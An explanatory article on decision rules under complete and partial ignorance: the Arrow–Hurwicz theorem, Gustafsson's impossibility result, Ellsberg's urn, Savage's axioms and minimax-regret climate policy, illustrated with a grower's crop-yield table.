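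The first six steps proceed as in the proof of the Arrow–Hurwicz theorem. Arrow and Hurwicz accept the sixth step, but Gustafsson treats it as a reason to reject one of the premises. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* independently makes the same observation and remarks that the axioms "sail very close to inconsistency".

Gustafsson argues that pairwise symmetry does not tacitly assume equal probabilities, since maximin, minimax regret and the Hurwicz index also satisfy it. These rules treat P and Q as equally good in the first table, but they do not weigh the states equally in every case.

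Every rule must therefore give up at least one of the five conditions. Gustafsson lists which conditions each rule violates, and the last column below shows how each violation appears in the tables. The list includes two refinements of maximin. *Leximin* compares the worst outcomes, then, if those tie, the second-worst, and so on. The *protective criterion* compares the worst outcomes after setting aside the states in which two acts do equally well.

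| Rule | What it gives up | What happens to P, Q and R |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Strong dominance | P and R tie at 1 |
| Hurwicz index | Strong dominance | P and R tie at 1 + α |
| Leximin | Splitting invariance | P and Q tie before the split; Q wins after it |
| Protective criterion | Transitivity | P ties with Q and Q with R, but R beats P |
| Minimax regret | Strong dominance and expansion consistency | P and R tie while Q is available; R wins without Q |
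| Equal-probability rule | Splitting invariance | P and Q tie before the split; Q wins after it |

Schwarz, in *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, notes that philosophers have contested several of the conditions. Lara Buchak has argued that risk-averse people need not obey strong dominance, and Amartya Sen that polite people need not obey expansion consistency, since a polite guest may take a slice of cake only if there is a larger one on the plate. Schwarz says these exceptions do not remove the problem, because the five conditions are still inconsistent for an imagined person who cares only about immediate pleasure.

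### Ways out and what they cost

Gustafsson gives up splitting invariance. The main objection to the equal-probability rule then applies to every plausible rule, and the remaining task is to find a list of states that is not arbitrary. He suggests counting two states as different if and only if some possible act has different outcomes in them. The test must cover all possible acts, not just the available ones, because otherwise the list of states would change with the menu and the rule would violate expansion consistency.

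This test counts the phases of the moon as different states, because somebody could bet on them. But it also divides the dry and mixed seasons by phase. With twelve states, four to a season, B's average returns to 6 and the rule picks B again. Not every division is so even, however, and Gustafsson concedes that the number of states would probably grow enormously.

Schwarz shows what can go wrong. Imagine that you have seen 1,000 ravens, all black, and must choose between £1 if the next raven is black and £1 if it is not. There are more ways to be non-black than to be black, and a possible act could distinguish any two of them. Gustafsson's version of the rule therefore seems to recommend betting against black. (Schwarz adds that the number of ways is probably infinite, in which case it is unclear how the rule applies at all.)

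Gustafsson could reply that someone who has seen 1,000 black ravens is not ignorant. That is fair, but the rule would have favoured non-black even before anyone saw a raven, merely because there are many other colours. Schwarz prefers Roger White's proposal to give two states equal probability only if the evidence is neutral between them. But under this proposal people first form degrees of belief and then act on them, so Schwarz does not regard it as a rule for ignorance.

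A smaller concession is to adopt Maskin's weaker form of splitting invariance, which applies only when no outcome of one act is as good as any outcome of the other. Leximin satisfies this condition because the worst outcomes of two such acts always differ, so the number of states doesn't affect the choice. Leximin also satisfies strong dominance, so the weaker condition is compatible with strong dominance. But leximin is pessimistic, and it picks crop A over crop B just as maximin does.

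Maskin also shows that if only the ranking of outcomes is meaningful, only leximin and its optimistic counterpart, which starts from the best outcome, satisfy consistency across menus, symmetry, strong dominance and independence of non-discriminating states. Adding weak pessimism leaves only leximin. On a lottery-based utility scale, the same four conditions, together with continuity and linearity, lead instead to the equal-probability rule.

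The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a rule that puts some weight on every outcome. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* arranges an act's utilities from worst to best, u₁ to uₙ, and scores the act by

w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

where the weights are not negative and sum to 1. Putting all the weight on u₁ gives maximin, dividing it between u₁ and uₙ gives the Hurwicz index, and equal weights give the equal-probability rule. With weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, crop A scores 4, B scores 5.6 and C scores 4.8, so the grower plants B, which no value of α could recommend. If every weight is positive, the rule satisfies strong dominance. In *Epistemic Risk and Picking Priors I* (2022), a chapter of a later book, Pettigrew interprets the weights as attitudes to risk.

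Positive weights rule out splitting invariance, by Gustafsson's theorem. The grower who learns about the moon now has six ranks to weight instead of three, and no choice of positive weights will preserve every earlier comparison. An attitude to risk may explain why bad outcomes get more weight than good ones, but it does not determine how many outcomes there are. Buchak defends a related view about choice behind the veil of ignorance. Weithman, in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, objects that her defence depends on a version of Harsanyi's equal-chance assumption.

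In *Rational Behavior under Complete Ignorance*, Jaffray and Cohen (1980) keep the idea that redescribing the states should not affect the choice, but they no longer require indifference to be transitive. Under the rules they characterise, the choice depends to a first approximation on the best and worst outcomes, and effects connected with particular events affect it only at second order. They observe that an axiom system like Arrow and Hurwicz's excludes those effects altogether because it requires indifference to be transitive.

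The protective criterion illustrates the drawback. A chooser who follows it would willingly swap R for Q and then Q for P, ending up with an act that is worse than R in one state and better in none. The chooser's decisions also violate Property A. The natural choices from the full menu are Q and R, since nothing beats them. If R is withdrawn, Property A allows only Q, but P and Q tie, so both should be chosen. This is milder than preferring P to Q, Q to R and R to P, because no act beats R. Still, the criterion gives up the single ranking of acts that the Arrow–Hurwicz theorem was meant to deliver.

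A defender of Arrow and Hurwicz can instead keep all four properties and accept only weak dominance. The index still prefers an act that is better in every state, so an improvement can result in a tie only if it leaves the outcomes in some states unchanged. The defender might add, correctly, that the rule allows either strain of crop B, so nobody has to choose the worse one. But that does not explain why the grower should be *indifferent* between them when one strain might do better and cannot do worse.

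Using strong dominance as a tie-breaker violates Property A, as the protective criterion did. On the menu of P, Q and R, where all three acts tie, the tie-breaker discards P because R dominates it. If R is then withdrawn, P ties with Q again. So the defender has to accept the tie between the two strains or adopt Jaffray and Cohen's position.

### The result without states

Dominance compares acts state by state, which is impossible when the chooser has only sets of outcomes, as in the version of the theorem by Ben Larbi and colleagues. Suppose one act yields 4 in one state and 2 in another, while a second act yields 3 and 1 in those same states. The first act is better in both states, but a chooser who knows only that one act might yield 4 or 2 and the other 3 or 1 cannot match the outcomes by state. The objection about the two strains of crop B also relies on a state-by-state comparison.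 A chooser comparing {1, 2, 9} with {1, 8, 9} cannot say that the 8 replaces the 2 in the same circumstances.

Averaging still fails if it ignores the states. Gustafsson considers giving equal probability to each distinct outcome of an act instead of to each state. P and R both yield either 1 or 2, so this version of the equal-probability rule ranks them equally, which violates strong dominance too.

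Ben Larbi and colleagues use two axioms. One lets the chooser set aside a shared outcome, and it alone implies that every act is exactly as good as an act with only the same best and worst outcomes. The other, Property A, only turns comparisons into a ranking.

This axiom ties {1, 8, 9} with {1, 9} in two steps, and people who care about the outcomes in between will object to one or the other. One step ranks {1, 9} at least as high as {1, 8, 9}. Someone who averages the outcomes will object that the extra 8 makes the 1 less likely. The other step ranks {1, 8, 9} at least as high as {1, 9}. Someone who follows leximin will object that the second-worst outcome of {1, 8, 9} is only 8, while that of {1, 9} is 9.

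The first objection depends on assuming that the number of possible outcomes is evidence about their chances, which contradicts splitting invariance. The second objection doesn't depend on that assumption. A leximin chooser cares about the next-worst outcome when the worst ones tie, and being ignorant of the chances doesn't show that this is a mistake.

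## Whether anyone is completely ignorant: Knightian and deep uncertainty

So far we have assumed that the grower is completely ignorant. Real growers know something about weather even in a strange valley, and many decision theorists doubt that anyone is completely ignorant. *Bayesians* go furthest, holding that a rational chooser always has probabilities, even without records to base them on.

### The case for always having probabilities

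Savage's argument starts from bets. As Ellsberg explains in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), we offer someone a prize on either of two events and infer from their choice which event they think is more likely. These comparisons behave like probabilities only if the person's choices meet certain conditions. The person must rank all acts transitively, and the size of the prize must not affect which event they bet on. By the *sure-thing principle*, a choice between two acts must not depend on what they yield in a state where both yield the same. Savage's axioms consist of these conditions and some more technical ones.

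The Hurwicz index violates the sure-thing principle. At α = ½, adding a fourth season in which crops A and C both yield 20 switched the choice from C to A, but C would have stayed ahead if both had yielded 5. A Bayesian will call this a fault in the index, since the two crops yield the same in the added season either way.

Schwarz argues more bluntly that "All rules for decision-making under ignorance are terrible." Suppose you come across a discarded plastic bag in a park, and a companion who knows no more about it than you do offers a deal. If the bag contains a red tetrahedron with "R.H.S." inscribed on it in green ink, you pay a penny. Otherwise you receive a million pounds. Under maximin, you should refuse, because accepting might cost you a penny and refusing cannot. Schwarz thinks such cases show that there is no good way to choose without probabilities, which helps to explain why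 any minimally rational person can always assign at least vague ones.

The Hurwicz index does better here. If we measure utility in pounds, accepting scores 1,000,000α − 0.01(1 − α), which is positive for any α above about one in a hundred million. But accepting is right because the bag is very unlikely to contain the tetrahedron, and the index doesn't take that into account. Suppose the deal instead pays a million pounds if the bag *does* contain the tetrahedron and costs £400,000 if it does not. At α = ½ accepting scores 300,000, so the index favours a nearly certain loss. Minimax regret also favours accepting, as does the equal-probability rule with two states, while only maximin favours refusing.

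A defender of these rules can reply that they are meant for people who are completely ignorant, and nobody is completely ignorant about the bag, because people know that litter seldom includes inscribed tetrahedra. The reply is fair, but complete ignorance looks rare if people know something even about an unopened bag in a park.

### Small worlds

Others accept Savage's theorem but limit where it applies. Savage himself called its domain a "small world". Heal and Millner, citing Binmore, report that Savage advised using the theory only where you can "look before you leap", meaning where the chooser can survey the states and the outcomes of each act in advance.

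Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, argue that in some situations it may be more rational to violate the axioms. Their example of near-complete ignorance is a lecture called "Cydophines and Abordites". Someone who has never seen either word, and does not know whether they refer to enzymes or points of grammar, has no reason to give any particular probability to the claim that all cydophines are abordites. Choosing one half does not help much, because the same reasoning would give one half to the same claim about semi-cydophines.

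Their more serious cases involve a health official considering a vaccine that prevents some deaths and causes others, and a government considering war against a country that may be building nuclear weapons. Suppose war is the best choice if the probability of a weapon within a year is 90%, but not if it is 20%. A government that chose 90% only to satisfy Savage's axioms could hardly defend the war.

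The dispute is about what rationality requires of beliefs. Savage's axioms require them to be consistent. Gilboa and colleagues also want them to be justified, and point out that someone certain that smoking is harmless can satisfy every axiom. When the evidence does not justify any particular probability, the two requirements conflict, and there may be no perfectly rational choice. One option is to keep to a default, such as peace or standard medical practice. Another is to compare choices by their worst cases, although Gilboa and colleagues concede that this violates the sure-thing principle.

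A Bayesian can answer that the government must decide anyway, and that its decision will fit some probabilities and not others. But one decision fits a wide range of probabilities, and only a large pattern of choices would narrow the range to a single number. Gilboa and colleagues question whether people have such a pattern. If a person may bet on red or black from either of two urns, four bets are available. In Savage's theory, each state must specify the draw from both urns, so there are four states and sixteen conceivable acts, and the person must rank all sixteen. Yet someone who draws from one urn never learns what the other would have produced. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that the axioms are more demanding when a theorist has constructed the states than when the states are given in the problem.

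This is a good argument against insisting on exact probabilities, but it gives less support to the Arrow–Hurwicz theorem, which assumes complete ignorance. The health official knows a great deal about vaccines and so is far from completely ignorant. The grower's table illustrates the theorem best, but it is a small world, with three familiar seasons and an outcome everyone will observe, and Savage's axioms are hard to resist in that setting.

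### Partial ignorance

*Partial ignorance* lies between having exact probabilities and having none. Ellsberg's best-known example is an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most of the people he asked would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No probability for black fits both choices, because the first implies a probability below one third and the second implies one above it. Ellsberg reports that some people kept to these choices after studying Savage's axioms, and that Savage was among them "when last tested by me".

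The same choices count against the index and maximin as descriptions of behaviour. All four bets on the urn yield either the prize or nothing, so they have the same best and worst outcomes, and both rules treat them as equally good. Ellsberg attributed the choices to the bettors' partial ignorance. They know that red has a probability of one third, but only that black's lies between zero and two thirds, so they face neither risk nor complete ignorance. He suspected that complete ignorance is "rare or nonexistent" but that considerable ignorance is common.

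We can describe such a person by the set of probability distributions that their information allows. Each act has an expected utility under each distribution in the set, and a rule can compare acts by the lowest and highest of these. Complete ignorance means that the set contains every distribution, including one that puts all the probability on an act's worst state and one that puts it all on the best. Because expected utility is an average, it can't be lower than the utility of the act's worst outcome or higher than that of its best, so these are the act's lowest and highest expected utilities.

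Now suppose the grower learns just enough to say that each season has a probability of at least 0.2:

| Crop | Every distribution allowed | Each season at least 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 to 4 | 4 to 4 |
| B | 1 to 9 | 4 to 7.2 |
| C | 0 to 12 | 2.4 to 7.2 |

B does worst when the dry season has a probability of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, which gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.2 × 9 = 4. It does best when the wet season has a probability of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, which gives 7.2. The index now gives B a score of 4 + 3.2α, against 4 for A and 2.4 + 4.8α for C. B therefore wins for every α strictly between 0 and 1, though it did not win for any α under complete ignorance.

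With a little information, the middle outcome counts again. The poor strain of B, which yields 2 in a mixed season instead of 8, now ranges from 2.8 to 6 and scores 1.2 less than the good strain at every α. In effect, the grower adds 0.6 of each crop's mean to 0.4 of its Hurwicz index. At α = ½ this puts weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 on the worst, middle and best outcomes, the same weights that led to B under the generalised criterion. These weights now partly reflect what the grower knows, rather than only an attitude to risk.

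Dividing the wet season by phases of the moon also causes no trouble, because the minimum of 0.2 applies to the season as a whole. The grower no longer treats a season and a quarter of one symmetrically, but someone who knows something about seasons has no reason to. Even weaker information can be enough, since B wins for at least some values of α with any minimum above 1/21, a little under 5%. But the grower has to justify the minimum, and a figure of 0.2 chosen for convenience is open to a milder form of the complaint about arbitrary probabilities.

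### Rules for sets of distributions

Ellsberg's 1961 rule gives weight ρ to an act's expected utility under the chooser's best estimate and 1 − ρ to its lowest expected utility, where ρ measures confidence in the estimate. If the prize has utility 6, the estimate gives each colour a probability of one third and ρ is ¼, then red scores 2, black 0.5, "red or yellow" 2.5 and "black or yellow" 4. These scores match the common choices. As evidence accumulates and ρ approaches 1, the rule approaches expected utility.

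Ellsberg developed further rules in his doctoral thesis, which he finished after the famous article, as Zappia (2015) points out in *Daniel Ellsberg on the Ellsberg Paradox*. His *restricted Hurwicz criterion* applies the index α, the weight on the best case, to the lowest and highest expected utilities over the distributions that the chooser still finds reasonable. In the urn, red scores 2, black 4α, "red or yellow" 2 + 4α and "black or yellow" 4. Any α below ½ produces the common pattern of choices, and any α above ½ produces the opposite pattern, which Ellsberg found in a minority of people. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) finds the same turning point, though its α is the weight on the worst case.

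The best-known rule of this kind is the case α = 0, *maximin expected utility*, which Gilboa and Schmeidler derived from axioms in 1989. Under their central axiom, uncertainty aversion, mixing two equally good acts never makes the chooser worse off. This axiom plays the role that convexity played for maximin. In *Cautious Dual-Self Expected Utility*, Nakamura and Yanagita (2025) observe that experiments have found many choices inconsistent with uncertainty aversion. They replace the axiom with one that requires only minimal uncertainty aversion, and arrive at a model in which the decision maker has two selves.

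For other values of α, applications came before the theory. Hartmann gave the first axioms of this kind for the index over sets only in 2021, and they cover every α except ½. *Dynamic Asset Pricing with α-MEU Model* (2025) uses the index for an investor who trades continuously. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) uses it for a central planner because it requires only the set of distributions, without weights over them. In both papers, α is the weight on the worst case.

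Choices may not reveal how ignorant someone is, because their attitude to ignorance also affects what they choose. In the urn example, suppose one bettor allows black any probability from 0 to 2/3 and has an α of ¼, while another allows only 1/6 to 1/2 and has an α of 0. Both score an act by its mean over the three colours minus one sixth of the gap between its black and yellow outcomes, so they agree about every bet on the urn. An observer cannot tell whether a bettor is very unsure and fairly cautious or less unsure and more cautious. *Beyond Uncertainty Aversion* (2019) proposes axioms that separate ignorance from attitude. Bleichrodt, Grant and Yang (2023), in *Testing Hurwicz Expected Utility*, show that experimenters can measure and test one special case of the index.

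*Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (2024) also does without α. Its rule makes one act better than another only if both its highest and its lowest expected utilities are higher. Under complete ignorance, this rule cannot rank any two of the grower's crops. But if each season has a probability of at least 0.25, B's expected utility ranges from 4.75 to 6.75 and C's from 3 to 6, while A's stays at 4, so B is better than both, however optimistic the grower is.

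Nehring questions these rules' aim of avoiding ambiguity. He argues that a rational chooser with a set of distributions should instead look for an act that holds up well across the set. His own choice rule seeks a compromise among the distributions. Whether an act is a good compromise depends on which other acts are available, so Nehring thinks such a chooser may legitimately violate consistency conditions like Property A. If he is right, the theorem's most ordinary-looking assumption does not hold for every rational chooser.

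### Climate policy

Climate economists have tried several of these rules because they face what policy writers call *deep uncertainty*, in which the probabilities, the right model or even the list of possibilities may be unknown or disputed. Heal and Millner compare the rules that use no probabilities (maximin, the Hurwicz index and minimax regret) with those that use sets of distributions. Because rules without probabilities discard whatever information there is, Heal and Millner think these rules may suit local plans for adapting to climate change, where forecasts are least informative.

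The global picture looks more like partial ignorance. Heal and Millner plot twenty estimated probability distributions for how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The distributions differ, especially in the chance of extreme warming, but they all make warming of less than 1°C very unlikely, and most assign much of the probability to warming between 2°C and 4.5°C. A rule based only on the most extreme conceivable warming would ignore this information.

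Heal and Millner describe an early application of maximin by Richard Woodward and Richard Bishop, who in 1997 used DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the economy and the climate. Woodward and Bishop considered two scenarios, a catastrophe and Nordhaus's base case, and allowed policy to change in 2085, once people had learned which was correct. Under maximin, the best policy was to plan for the catastrophe and change course later if the base case proved correct.

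With two scenarios there are no outcomes in between, so the main objection to the Arrow–Hurwicz theorem does not apply. But if every policy does worse in the catastrophe, the index equals expected utility with a probability of 1 − α for the catastrophe, and using maximin amounts to setting that probability to 1. The advice depends heavily on how bad a catastrophe the modeller chose to include.

Charles Manski and his co-authors prefer minimax regret. In *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy With Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022) define 42 states by combining six climate models with seven discount rates, from 1% to 7% a year, which set how much less future costs count than present ones. They compare 43 policies, made up of the optimal policy for each state and doing nothing. Minimax regret leads to a discount rate of 2%, and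 for most of the parameter values they try, the chosen policy keeps warming below 2°C above the level of 1900–10.

Minimax regret violates Property A, as crop E showed, but the violation matters less here. Crop E changed the choice by raising the best available yield in a dry season. DeCanio and colleagues already measure regret against the best feasible policy in each state, so adding another feasible policy to the 43 cannot raise any policy's regret, though a new technology could. In any case, Dominitz and Manski (2026) give such axioms less weight in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*. They aim to help people make better decisions in practice and do not value consistency across hypothetical menus for its own sake.

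They are more troubled by the list of models. They write that nothing justifies assuming that one of the six is correct, and that perhaps no model yet proposed is fully accurate.

### Possibilities that nobody has listed

Arrow and Hurwicz do gain something by not fixing the list of states, because a grower who later notices a distinction between states need not reconsider if it doesn't affect the crops. Even if it does affect them, the choice stays the same as long as each crop's best and worst outcomes don't change.

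The chooser has no protection against a possibility that nobody has thought of and that changes the best or worst outcome. According to Heal and Millner, scientists did not recognise until the 1990s that warming might shut down the Gulf Stream. Dominitz and Manski give an example from economics. A study treated the American central bank as dividing its belief among three models of the economy, starting from the end of 1959. Economists had not yet developed two of the models, so the study gave each of those two a starting probability of 0.01.

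Suppose the grower suspects there may be a fourth kind of season, in which any crop could yield anything from 0 to 12. All three crops now have a worst outcome of 0 and a best of 12, so every rule in the Arrow–Hurwicz family ranks them equally. The theorem can guide a choice only when the acts have known extremes that differ, and a vague suspicion like the grower's is enough to remove the difference.

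Walker and Dietz (2018), in *A representation result for choice under conscious unawareness*, find the same difficulty in climate policy. If cutting emissions by 90% or by 30% could each lead to any outcome in the range, a model that allows no beliefs about the likelihood of those outcomes must rank the two policies equally. That seems plainly wrong, since we know the climate is sensitive to greenhouse gases.

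As a remedy, Dominitz and Manski propose setting bounds on welfare in the unlisted state, which turns it into a "partially known unknown". If the grower can say that no two crops' yields would differ by more than 2 in the fourth season, then no crop's regret there exceeds 2, and minimax regret still chooses B. This bound does not help when using the Hurwicz index if the yields themselves could still lie anywhere from 0 to 12.

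Dominitz and Manski also let the chooser give each state a *degree of membership* between 0 and 1, according to how seriously to take it. Unlike probabilities, these numbers need not sum to 1. Multiplying regrets by them works well, because a state with membership 0 can't raise the maximum regret. Multiplying utilities by them and applying maximin does not. If the grower gives the wet season a membership of 0, every crop scores 0 there. That becomes the worst score for all three crops, so they tie because of a season the grower has dismissed. The index has the same defect when its utilities are weighted this way and α is below 1.

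Walker and Dietz call a person who suspects that the list is incomplete *consciously unaware*. Their example is an oil trader who can think of only two things that would affect the price, peace or war in the Middle East, and knows that neither determines it. The trader understands exactly what decides a certain horse race. Given a choice between $100 if the oil price ends up above $110 and $100 if the horse wins, the trader prefers the bet on the horse. Given a choice between $100 if the price does *not* end up above $110 and $100 if the horse loses, the trader again prefers the bet on the race. Together these choices violate the sure-thing principle, but Walker and Dietz think that an aversion to bets one does not understand can justify them.

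In their theory, the chooser assigns probabilities to the listed states and, within each state, to the payoffs each act might yield for reasons nobody has identified. A separate function expresses how much the chooser dislikes the second kind of uncertainty. The policymaker can then prefer the 90% cut, but only by forming beliefs about the effects of unknown causes, which Arrow and Hurwicz do not require. The chooser must still know a bounded range that contains every possible payoff.
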